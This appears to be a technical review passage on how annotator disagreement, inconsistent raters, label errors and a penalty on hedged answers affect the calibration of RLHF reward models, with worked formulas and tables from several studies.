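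Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, and collected 25 ratings for each of 750 single responses. They then compared the human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language-model judges. These scores correlated substantially less with the average human rating where annotators disagreed most, and also where the responses were of similar quality.

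Jiang and colleagues describe this as poorer calibration, but a correlation doesn't show whether a probability of 0.8 is too high. Part of the drop may also be a statistical artefact. When people split almost evenly on every pair, the average preferences all lie near zero, and a correlation over a narrow range is lower even if the model's errors are no larger. The result is good evidence that these scores carry little information about contested pairs, but it doesn't measure the size of the overconfidence.

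### Annotators who contradict themselves

All of this assumes that each person has a preference to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who gave different ratings to the same or very similar content. They used two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rate model responses, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. They used an embedding model to find similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency.

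In PRISM, 136 of 683 comparisons (20%) were inconsistent. The rate in PluriHarms was 36%, but it is based on only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so some difference in ratings was expected. The other three pairs are a cleaner test because both prompts had the same meaning. In those pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

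For PRISM, the researchers also narrowed the inconsistencies down to 44 cases in which one person had rated an identical response to an identical prompt. They classified each case by hand:

- They called 25 of them non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion and answered because the task required it. One annotator gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100.
- In 14 cases, the person seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got an 87 and a 54 from the same annotator, who may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
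- Four cases looked like confusion or careless reading, and one like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

These numbers describe the contradictions that the team found, not ratings in general.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing random noise would have left the average rating much the same, so the inconsistent annotators were not simply adding noise. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

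Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data toward permissive judgments. They may be right, but the rating scale could also produce some of this pattern, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves. A filter for consistency may therefore select strict annotators rather than careful ones. They didn't train reward models on the filtered data, and they leave open whether filtering would improve such models.

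Inconsistency also makes a split vote harder to interpret. A 60–40 split can mean that 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, or that each person would choose A six times out of ten. A probability of 0.6 is correct in both cases, but only in the first could a developer satisfy everyone by giving each group the response it prefers. Developers have to ask the same people the same question more than once to tell the two cases apart.

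### Training on the distribution of preferences

Developers can train on split votes with the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, by replacing the majority labels with individual votes or vote shares. The loss is a form of the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, which means that its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequency of the labels.

The change is larger for language models that act as judges, because developers usually train them to name a winner. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state the probability that response B is better than response A. They tested two methods with the same budget of 50,000 labels. One was supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, where the model learned to write down the share of votes for B. The other was reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one label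 each, with either a logarithmic reward or this one, based on the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the label favours B and 0 if it favours A. If 60% of labels favour B, a judge that states 1 receives an average reward of 0.60, while one that states 0.6 receives 0.76, the highest possible average. A reward for naming the right winner would give the judge no reason to state 0.6 rather than 1, because the reward is the same whether the judge is certain of B or barely leans toward it.

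Li and colleagues tested the judges on about 1,000 prompts with ten labels each. The squared error in the table compares each stated probability with the share of the ten labels, so it is the most direct measure of whether a judge has learned how the labels split.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B: squared error | ECE | Qwen-2.5-7B: squared error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untuned model's token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
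| the same with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.147 |
| reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error on both models, but temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE on Gemma and needs only one fitted number. Training also improved the judges in ways that rescaling can't. The Gemma judge agreed with the majority label on 87% of pairs, up from 81%, and the Qwen judge picked the same winner in 90% of cases when the responses swapped places, up from 65%.

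Li and colleagues suggest that a budget is better spent on many prompts with one label each than on fewer prompts with ten. That fits the result Tao and colleagues got with single random labels. However, the two groups of judges also differed in training method, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of reinforcement learning.

A more serious objection is that one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced all the labels for training and for the main test. It judged each pair under randomly chosen personas to imitate a varied population. The judges therefore learned how Gemini's verdicts vary, which may differ from how people's do. Zhang and colleagues found that a language-model judge named a winner in 73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones, so human disagreement hardly affected how often it named one. Personas, which they didn't use,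 might help.

Li and colleagues tested their judges on a dataset with three human annotators per pair. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the human majority on 73% of pairs, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This shows that the judge can often pick the response most annotators prefer, but not that 60% of people agree with its choice when it outputs a probability of 0.6. The 25 votes per pair that Jiang and colleagues collected would allow a much better test of that.

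Padmakumar and colleagues also used artificial votes, having Llama-3 70B judge each training pair ten times. They changed the loss so that the reward model had to score the two responses further apart when the ten votes agreed. On prompts with several good answers, the reward model's average error fell from 0.26 to 0.23. They caution that evidence is mixed on whether language models can reproduce the variety of human preferences.

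### The population's split or the correct answer

Training on the distribution of preferences assumes that the reward model should predict how people would vote. Padmakumar and colleagues define its target as the share of users who prefer a response. On this view, keeping only the majority label discards information needed to train the model, because it hides the minority's votes.

Researchers have also long treated votes as evidence about a single correct label. Suppose five annotators answer a factual question, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they split four to one and neither answer was more likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are 4³, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.98. The vote share of 0.8 is far too low as an estimate of that probability, though it may be a good estimate of how a larger group would vote.

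*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) reports this pattern in real data, where vote shares are underconfident about the correct label. Methods that model each annotator's reliability are overconfident instead, likely because people share misconceptions, so five votes contain less independent evidence than the formula assumes.

The split is the only sensible target for the necklace question, because no answer is correct. The split is also a reasonable target when people have no real preference. If they pick between two greetings at random, the split is about 50–50 and the reward gap is close to zero, so the reward does not push PPO towards either greeting.

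The split among annotators is a bad target for a reward model when one response is true and the other false. If most annotators prefer the false response, PPO will push the language model toward it even if the reward model predicts the split perfectly. Taking a majority vote makes this worse. If 60% of people prefer the false response, it wins 68% of majority votes among five annotators.

Many pairs differ in both accuracy and style, as when the more accurate response is also longer. A single preference label doesn't record which one the annotator was judging, so developers who want to preserve disagreement about style but use the correct answer for facts need separate labels. HelpSteer2 has separate grades for helpfulness and correctness. But if annotators can't tell which response is true, their correctness grades will contain the same mistake, however many people grade each pair.

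## What random label errors do to a reward model's probabilities

In a random label error, an annotator clicks the wrong button or mixes up the two responses, and the worse one enters the dataset as chosen. Unlike a split vote, such an error carries no information about the annotators. These errors mostly leave the ranking of responses intact, but they pull the reward model's probabilities toward 0.5.

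Suppose a share p of labellers prefer response A, and each label then flips with probability ε, whatever the pair contains. A label in favour of A can arise in two ways. Either the labeller preferred A and the label stayed as it was, or the labeller preferred B and the label flipped. The new share of labels for A is therefore

p′ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

Suppose the correct label favors response A over response B with probability p = 0.9, and each label is flipped at random with probability ε = 0.2. The recorded label then favors A with probability p′ = 0.74. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the frequency of the recorded labels, so the reward gap between A and B falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

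Subtracting 0.5 from both sides shows why the ranking survives:

p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5)

As long as fewer than half the labels flip, p′ stays on the same side of 0.5 as p. Only the distance from 0.5 shrinks. These are the reward gaps that fit the flipped labels:

| Share who prefer A | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
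| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 |

Random label flips shrink the reward gap between two responses, and they shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. If 20% of labels are flipped, a response that every annotator prefers gets only 80% of the labels, so the model should not learn a gap larger than ln 4, or about 1.39. Temperature scaling can't fully reverse this because it divides every gap by the same number.

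The shrunken gaps are also no longer consistent with each other. If response A scores 2.2 above B and B scores 2.2 above C, then A scores 4.4 above C. After 20% of labels are flipped at random, the label frequencies correspond to gaps of 1.05 between A and B, 1.05 between B and C, and 1.34 between A and C. A reward model gives each response a single score, so its gap between A and C has to equal the sum of the other two. It therefore can't match all three frequencies, and it fits a probability that is too high for A against C and too low for the closer pairs.

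### Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Shen and colleagues tested how much of this reward models can take. They trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and LMSYS, a set of user votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena. In a growing share of the training pairs, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses at random. Accuracy held up well until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels. The table gives the accuracy at 30% flips as a percentage of each model's peak:

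| Training data | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

These percentages make the models look better than they are, because guessing is right half the time. If a reward model's accuracy peaks at 70%, guessing achieves 71% of that peak. At 78.9% of its peak, the model's accuracy would be 55%, so it would have lost most of its advantage over guessing.

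With unlimited data, random flips below 50% would not reduce accuracy, but in a finite dataset they do, because each label carries a weaker signal. At a flip rate of ε, the number of labels needed to tell which response people prefer grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 6 at 30% flips, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. This would explain why accuracy changes little as the flip rate first rises and then drops quickly. Preference datasets also have more labels than reward models need to reach most of their accuracy. Shen and colleagues found that 10–25% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, depending on the model, were enough for more than 95% of the accuracy reached with the full dataset, while PKU-SafeRLHF needed at least half.

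By that reasoning HH-RLHF should tolerate flips best, yet it came last for three of the four models. Errors that were already in the data could be the reason. Two rounds of random flips combine by multiplication:

1 − 2ε(total) = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂)

If 15% of the labels were wrong to begin with, flipping 30% of all labels at random brings the total to 36%. Shen and colleagues also suspect that HH-RLHF was noisier to begin with, because the probabilities of models trained on it collapsed toward 0.5 sooner. But they also found that the two responses in each comparison are often very similar, so people's preferences between them may be weaker, which would produce the same early collapse without any wrong labels.

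A newer set of tests used graded labels. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on HelpSteer2 comparisons with seven grades, from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their model learns a threshold ζ between each grade and the next, along with the scores:

P(grade k or lower) = σ(ζₖ − reward gap)

They then replaced between 25% and 100% of the training labels with random grades. At 25%, the model performed as well as the baseline trained on clean labels, and at 50% it still learned something useful.

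Replacing a label with a random grade is milder than flipping it, because the random grade is often right by chance. If all seven grades are equally likely, three favour the wrong response and one is a tie. Replacing 25% of the labels therefore inverts only about 11% of clear preferences, and replacing 50% inverts about 21%. Both rates are within the range where Shen and colleagues also saw little damage.

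In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels by one grade. Average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 0.843 with clean labels and stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 even when they moved every label. They attribute this to the thresholds, which can move along with the grades. It must also help that a one-grade shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse the preference.

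### Why calibration error can fall as labels get worse

Shen and colleagues also measured calibration. A reward model built from Llama2-7B-chat and trained on UltraFeedback had an ECE of 0.183. After they flipped 30% of the labels, its ECE fell to 0.086.

What this means depends on which labels they scored the model against. The appendix identifies the test pairs as examples from RewardBench, which is separate from UltraFeedback. The paper never states outright that the RewardBench labels were left alone, but it describes the flips as a change to the training data. The comparison was therefore most likely between a model trained on flipped labels and a test set with intact ones. For a model that was perfectly calibrated to start with, these are the possible combinations when 90% of people prefer A and the flip rate is 20%:

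| Training labels | Test labels | Model's probability | Observed frequency | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 0.90 | 0.90 | calibrated |
| flipped | intact | 0.74 | 0.90 | underconfident by 0.16 |
| intact | flipped | 0.90 | 0.74 | overconfident by 0.16 |
| flipped | flipped | 0.74 | 0.74 | calibrated |

The second row applies here, so flips should make calibration worse. The ECE fell instead, so the original model must have been poorly calibrated on RewardBench, and it was probably overconfident.

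Suppose a reward model gave its preferred response a probability of 0.95 on every pair and was right 77% of the time. Its ECE would be 0.18. Flipping 30% of the training labels would shrink 0.95 to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 = 0.68. If the model still preferred the same responses, it would still be right 77% of the time, and its ECE would be 0.09. These invented numbers come close to the measured ones. In this example, the flips replace a large overconfidence with a smaller underconfidence rather than repairing the model's calibration, and they destroy much of the information in the labels.

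Dividing the original model's reward gaps by about 2.4 is a much better way to treat overconfidence. It would lower the predicted probability from 0.95 to 0.77 and the ECE to zero without changing any labels.

Shen and colleagues recommend that people who publish a preference dataset also report the calibration error of reward models trained on it. This is useful, but the noisier of two datasets could have the lower error. It would help to also report whether the models are overconfident or underconfident, which ECE doesn't show.

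Measuring the size of a model's mistakes has a similar weakness. Afsharrad and colleagues compared an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with their own graded model on RewardBench. The ordinary model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, with an average reward gap of 3.83 in favour of the worse response. Some gaps were as large as 20, which corresponds to odds of nearly half a billion to one. The graded model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, with an average gap of 0.50 and none above 2.5.

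Making fewer errors is a clear improvement. Afsharrad and colleagues also take the smaller gaps on misranked pairs as a sign of better calibration. They may well be right, but a model that halved all its gaps would halve these too, whether or not its calibration improved. Judging whether the model's confidence is right also requires looking at the pairs it ranked correctly.

### What errors in the test labels do

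The flip formula applies to test sets too. Take a perfectly calibrated reward model and the pairs to which it gives a probability of 0.95. If 10% of the test labels are inverted at random, it will seem to be right on

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.86

of them, or 86%. The model looks overconfident by nine percentage points although only the test is at fault. At a probability of 0.6, the apparent error is just two points. Bad test labels therefore produce the usual picture of an overconfident model, with an error that grows with confidence.

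For a calibrated model, the apparent ECE is ε × (2c − 1), where ε is the fraction of test labels that are wrong and c is the model's average confidence in the response it prefers. With 10% wrong labels and an average confidence of 0.8, the apparent ECE is 0.06. *RewardUQ* reports values below 0.1 for its better-examined methods, so label errors in a test set can account for a substantial part of the ECE measured for today's reward models.

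When the training and test labels come from the same annotators, the two distortions can cancel, as in the last row of the table above. A reward model trained and tested on HH-RLHF may get a very low ECE because its probabilities match the frequencies of the recorded labels, including the erroneous ones. The same model would be underconfident if tested against corrected labels.

Errors in test labels can also lower a reward model's measured accuracy. The reward model implied by one of Song and colleagues' DPO runs agreed with 68.45% of the labels in the HH-RLHF test split. Gemini, which they used as an arbitrator, judged 18.4% of the labels in a random sample from that split to be wrong. If that rate were right and the label errors were independent of the model's own errors, the model's true accuracy would be (0.6845 − 0.184)/(1 − 2 × 0.184), or about 79%. Both assumptions are doubtful, but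 the example shows how far measured accuracy can be from true accuracy.

The team itself made a far smaller correction, flipping 142 test labels that Gemini had judged inverted and removing 49 other faulty pairs. These edits affected about 2% of the test set and raised measured accuracy by 0.7 points, to 69.18%, with no change to the model. That is nearly as much as the 0.9-point change that *Aligning to Illusions* reports for flipping 10% of the training labels.

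### Whether reward models memorise wrong labels

All of this assumes that a reward model learns the average over many similar pairs. A large network can also memorize individual pairs. When it memorizes a mislabeled pair, it gives the wrong label a high probability for that pair. Flipped labels then produce large reward gaps in the wrong direction as well as small ones in the right direction.

Pan and colleagues argue that standard training compels a reward model to memorise errors in this way. Their theoretical support is a decomposition of the average loss:

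average loss = (1 − ε) × loss on the true label + ε × loss on the wrong label

They conclude that lowering the total means fitting the wrong labels too. But with two possible labels, the total is the same average that leads to the flip formula, and it is lowest when the model predicts the shrunken probability p′. If ε is below 0.5, the model still ranks the responses correctly. The decomposition is therefore a reason to expect the model to lose confidence. For the model to memorise wrong labels, something more is needed, such as many passes over a finite set of labels.

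Their experiments leave the matter open. Pan and colleagues labelled single responses as good or bad, flipped 20% of those labels, and trained a small network on embeddings from an existing reward model. Training could run for 600 epochs (passes through the data) but stopped early if 30 epochs brought no improvement. They then measured the squared error on intact test labels, for ordinary training and for their own method, SelectiveRM:

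| Dataset | Ordinary training | SelectiveRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.013 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.057 | 0.032 |

Shrinkage alone could produce the higher error of ordinary training, which Pan and colleagues read as confirmation of memorisation. A model trained with 20% of labels flipped that has memorised nothing should output 0.8 for a response that is certainly good and 0.2 for one that is certainly bad. Each output is off by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the squared error, more than any of the differences in the table. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have had to check how the trained model scored the flipped records.

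Song and colleagues did run that kind of check, on errors that real annotators had made. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on HH-RLHF with DPO and followed different groups of training pairs through the run. A pair counts as fitted here if the implicit reward of the chosen response is higher than that of the rejected one. With equal rewards the loss would be 0.69. After 1,200 of 1,254 steps, the groups stood as follows:

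| Training pairs | Pairs fitted | Average reward gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean sample | 71% | +0.72 | 0.54 |
| confirmed errors | 41% | −0.22 | 0.96 |
| confirmed errors found through random pairs | 45% | −0.10 | 0.91 |

The model mostly learned the opposite of the wrong labels, even though it was trained on them. At step 100, the clean pairs and the confirmed errors had almost the same loss. After that, loss fell on the clean pairs and rose on the confirmed errors.

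The team also compared each pair's gradient at step 100, the direction of change that would affect its loss most, with the model's actual change up to step 600. That change pointed toward a higher loss for 56.7% of the confirmed errors and 37.0% of the clean pairs. Training on the other pairs tended to undo the model's fit to the wrong labels.

The audit selected these errors with the same Qwen model, so it may have picked labels that Qwen was already unlikely to fit. But the DPO run fitted the 245 errors in the last row of the table hardly better, and Gemini found those by judging randomly drawn pairs. This is only partial evidence against a selection effect, because Gemini's preferences may overlap with Qwen's.

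The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they trained their models differently. Song and colleagues trained for a single epoch and updated only a small set of added weights, so the model saw each wrong label once and had little opportunity to memorise it. Pan and colleagues allowed hundreds of epochs. Common practice lies between those extremes. Afsharrad and colleagues, for instance, trained every model for eight epochs. A direct test would flip a known set of labels and record the reward gap on exactly those pairs after each epoch. Until someone runs that test on a full-sized reward model, it's reasonable to expect that a short run will resist isolated errors, but less certain that a long one will.

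### When the error rate depends on the pair

Song and colleagues studied labels that contradict the rest of the data. A model learns these labels less readily because similar pairs train it toward the opposite preference. Systematic errors agree with the rest of the data, so similar pairs reinforce them.

To include them, the flip formula needs an error rate ε(x) that varies with the content x of the pair. Imagine that labellers get 60% of one kind of pair wrong, because the worse response sounds more authoritative. A preference that should be 0.9 becomes

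(1 − 2 × 0.6) × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.42

The reward gap changes from +2.20 to −0.32, so the model now ranks the worse response higher. If such pairs make up a tenth of the dataset and all other labels are correct, the overall error rate is 6%, which is very low by the standards of the flipping experiments.

More data makes up for the signal that random flips weaken, but when errors follow a pattern, it only makes the model more confident in the wrong frequency. Test labels from the same annotators contain the same mistake, so they don't reveal the problem. A result such as "accuracy survives 30% label noise" is therefore very weak evidence about real annotation errors, some of which follow a pattern.

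### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Researchers have adapted several training losses to data with wrong labels. The losses are based on different assumptions about the errors, and these assumptions affect calibration more than the formulas do.

Label smoothing replaces the certain label with a slightly uncertain one. Instead of a target of 1 for the chosen response, the model gets a target of 1 − α:

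loss = −(1 − α) log σ(gap) − α log σ(−gap)

With α = 0.1, the loss on a single pair is lowest at a gap of 2.2, and a larger gap increases it. This limits the damage from memorised labels. However, smoothing treats every label as equally doubtful, and it adds to the shrinkage from random flips. In the running example, flips had already reduced the probability from 0.90 to 0.74, and smoothing lowers it further to 0.69.

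A refined version varies the target with the strength of the preference. Afsharrad and colleagues describe one whose targets range from 0.95 for "significantly better" down to 0.65 for "negligibly better", but object that someone has to choose these numbers by hand. On RewardBench, they found this method much less accurate than their learned thresholds with Llama trained on HelpSteer2 (0.722 against 0.843) but more accurate with Zephyr on the same data (0.807 against 0.768). Neither method was more accurate with both models.

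A noise-corrected loss goes the other way and tries to recover the original probability. One form, forward correction, builds the flips into the prediction:

loss = −log[(1 − 2ε) σ(gap) + ε]

The model's σ(gap) now stands for the preference before any label flipped, and the expression in brackets stands for the label recorded in the dataset. If ε is right, training restores the gap of 2.20. With ε at 0.2, the loss on a label that the model strongly contradicts is also at most 1.61, whereas the ordinary loss would keep growing with the gap.

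Another form combines the ordinary losses for both possible labels:

loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(gap) − ε × loss(−gap)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the loss on clean labels. On a single pair, however, the second term makes the loss fall without limit as the gap grows. A network that can fit each pair separately can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident, even on pairs whose labels are wrong.

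Both corrections need to know ε. Suppose the true flip rate is 20%, so that 74% of the labels favour A. What forward correction recovers depends on the rate the developer enters:

| Assumed flip rate | Recovered preference for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 26% | 1.00 | unlimited |
| 30% | 1.10, which is impossible | unlimited |

Correcting for label errors with too low an assumed error rate leaves the reward model with some underconfidence, while a rate slightly too high makes it treat a clear preference as a certainty. Published error rates for HH-RLHF range from about 15% to 39%, so a correction based on the wrong audit could do more harm than the errors themselves.

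The labels alone don't determine ε. A share of 74% may come from a 90% preference with 20% flips, or from a population in which 74% prefer A and nobody made a mistake. In the second case, correcting for 20% flips would remove part of a real disagreement. More elaborate methods estimate separate error rates for different kinds of records, but Pan and colleagues warn that such estimates are brittle for inputs as complex as text. In their tests, forward correction only slightly reduced the squared error, for example from 0.089 to 0.083 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of the methods that used estimated error rates reached 0.065.

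SelectiveRM ignores suspect records instead of applying a correction formula. It compares each label with the model's predictions for other records and gives each pair a mismatch score, the distance between the two texts' embeddings plus the loss of the prediction against the label. It then looks for the way to match labels with predictions that gives the lowest total score, but matches only a fixed share of the data. Matching a label that contradicts the predictions for similar texts adds a lot to the total, so that label tends to stay unmatched, and unmatched records don't affect the next training step. SelectiveRM redoes the matching from scratch each time, so a record left out once can be used later.

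The method assumes that wrong labels look different from the rest of the data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if errors follow a regular pattern, as they would in the authoritative-tone example. If it used Cleanlab's estimate for HH-RLHF, it would also leave out 39% of the records.

Even with an accurate estimate, dropping labels that look wrong can damage calibration. If 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other, the minority's labels look just like errors. Dropping them trains the reward model as if everyone agreed, much as keeping only unanimous votes does. Pan and colleagues report squared error, absolute error and explained variance against binary labels, so finding out how often this happens would require a test against vote shares.

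## The penalty on expressed uncertainty

Random label errors lower a reward model's confidence in all its predictions, whereas labellers who mark answers down for admitting doubt train it specifically to score a confident tone higher, whether or not the answer is right. Of all systematic label errors, this one affects calibration most directly. Tuning a language model against such a reward model encourages it to drop hedges, which help readers decide which answers to check.

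### Hedges in chosen and rejected responses

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this error in four preference datasets: HH-RLHF, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons and Summarize with Feedback, and a collection called Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise. The team had earlier collected 105 hedges and 76 emphatic phrases, such as "I'm certain", from language models' answers to exam questions. It then counted how many chosen and rejected responses contained phrases of each kind. The last column follows from the other two:

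| Phrase in the response | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Share of responses with the phrase that lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 52.9% |
| emphatic phrase | 2.72% | 2.95% | 52.0% |

Labellers slightly disfavoured hedged responses, but they didn't prefer emphatic responses to plain ones either. In direct comparisons, they chose plain responses 9% more often than emphatic ones, and hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. If these figures are differences in percentage points, labellers chose the plain response over the hedged one about 54.5% of the time.

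Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty rather than in favor of certainty. There is good evidence that annotators don't favor certainty, but the evidence for a bias against uncertainty in particular is less clear, because emphatic responses lost to plain ones by as much as hedged responses did. The evidence that annotators penalize hedging more than emphasis comes mainly from pairs that compare a hedged response with an emphatic one, and these must be rare because each kind of phrase occurs in 5% of responses or fewer.

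Although emphasis is not rewarded, a language model that drops its hedges still sounds nearly as certain as one that adds "I'm sure", because people read plain statements as confident. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people obscure questions about capital cities with only the opening of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain openings 86% of the time, emphatic ones 89% and hedged ones about 10%.

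Penalizing expressed uncertainty also deprives readers of a useful cue for when to rely on an answer. When the AI's emphatic answers were always right and its hedged answers always wrong, participants learned to rely on almost all of the emphatic answers and almost none of the hedged ones, and they made the right decision 97% of the time.

### Whether the hedged answers were worse

The audit didn't check which responses were correct. If hedged answers were wrong more often, labellers would have rejected them more often even without a bias against hedging.

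This could easily explain the whole lean. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to answer exam questions and express their certainty, answers with an emphatic phrase were right 53% of the time and answers with a hedge 32%. Imagine a labeller who sees one of each, always prefers a right answer to a wrong one, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the two answers are right or wrong independently, the emphatic one is right and the hedged one wrong in 36% of pairs, the reverse is true in 15%, and the coin decides the other 49%. The labeller then chooses the emphatic answer with probability

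0.36 + 0.49/2 ≈ 0.60

This labeller has no preference about tone, but hedged answers still lose by about 20 percentage points, compared with 8 in the audit. The example shows only that correctness could be the cause of the audit's gap, because the accuracies it uses came from difficult multiple-choice questions, while the datasets contain summaries, advice and conversation, often written by older models. If the hedged responses in the datasets were instead better than average, labellers' real aversion to hedges would be larger than the audit suggests.

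People who can check an answer seem to ignore hedges when judging whether it is correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a small test in which nine people judged whether answers were correct, using a reference answer. Three of them saw 100 answers in plain form, three saw emphatic versions and three saw hedged versions. Their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% respectively. However, someone who knows that two answers are both right may still prefer the one without the hedge, and labellers of preference data rarely have a reference answer.

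A proper test would show labellers the same answer with and without a hedge, or record the correctness of both responses in each pair and analyse only the pairs in which they are equally correct. No one seems to have done this yet, so the claim that human labels are biased against expressed uncertainty is plausible but unproven.

A reward model can learn to penalise hedges from biased labels, but also from correct labels if hedges tend to accompany wrong answers in the training data. A model that can't check the facts will then predict labels better by treating a hedge as a bad sign, so it also penalises correct answers that contain one. The cause matters more for the repair than for the reward model. Biased labels have to be replaced, while a misleading correlation requires pairs in which hedging varies independently of correctness, which the datasets mostly lack.

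### How a small preference becomes a bonus for confidence

Suppose that labellers compare pairs that are equal except that one response is confident and the other hedged, and that they choose the confident one 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a reward gap of

ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20

If labellers do this for wrong answers as well as right ones, the reward model learns a bonus of 0.20 for confidence in both cases.

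What the bonus does depends on how well labellers can tell right from wrong. The table compares a correct answer with a hedge to a wrong answer without one, assuming that the bonus simply adds to the gap for correctness:

| Labellers who prefer the correct answer when tone is equal | Gap for correctness | Gap after the bonus | Probability for the correct, hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
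| 55% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.00 | 0.88 |

The bonus labellers give to confident wording hardly matters if nine in ten of them spot the mistake. But if they can't check the facts, it decides the comparison, and they prefer the confident false answer to the hedged one. Readers are also least able to spot errors on the questions labellers can't check, and most need the hedge there.

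Like other systematic errors, the bonus doesn't raise the ECE on the same labellers' choices, and collecting more of their labels won't correct it. The uncertainty-aware reward models in *RewardUQ* wouldn't detect it either, because their confidence bounds describe uncertainty due to limited data, and here the data are clear. A bonus of 0.20 is small compared with the other differences between two responses, but optimisation can amplify it.

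### The order that a sound reward model should follow

To judge whether a reward model treats doubt sensibly, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on what labellers happened to prefer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose one for questions with a known answer. From the highest score to the lowest, the order should be:

1. correct and plain
2. correct and hedged
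3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and plain

A hedge should therefore cost something when the answer is right and earn something when it is wrong. Both halves are needed to make honest hedging worthwhile. Let a be the reward that a hedge costs on a correct answer, b the reward that it earns on a wrong one, and q the probability that the answer is right. Hedging raises the expected reward when

(1 − q) × b > q × a, or equivalently q < b / (a + b)

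If a and b are equal, hedging raises the expected reward whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right. If b is three times a, hedging raises it whenever the answer has less than a 75% chance of being right. With the confidence bonus from the last example, a is 0.20 and b is −0.20, so the left side is negative and hedging lowers the expected reward no matter how likely the answer is to be wrong.

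The last step in the order, from "wrong and hedged" to "wrong and plain", is therefore the crucial one. A reward model can always rank correct answers above wrong ones and still not reward a language model for expressing doubt. The standard assumes that the reward model can to some extent distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and Fein and colleagues limit it to tasks where this is so.

### What probes of reward models found

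Zhou and colleagues ran the first test of this penalty alongside their audit. They used a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, which had been trained on the four datasets, to score openings of responses to questions such as "What is the capital of X?". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones, such as "I think it's", −1.86.

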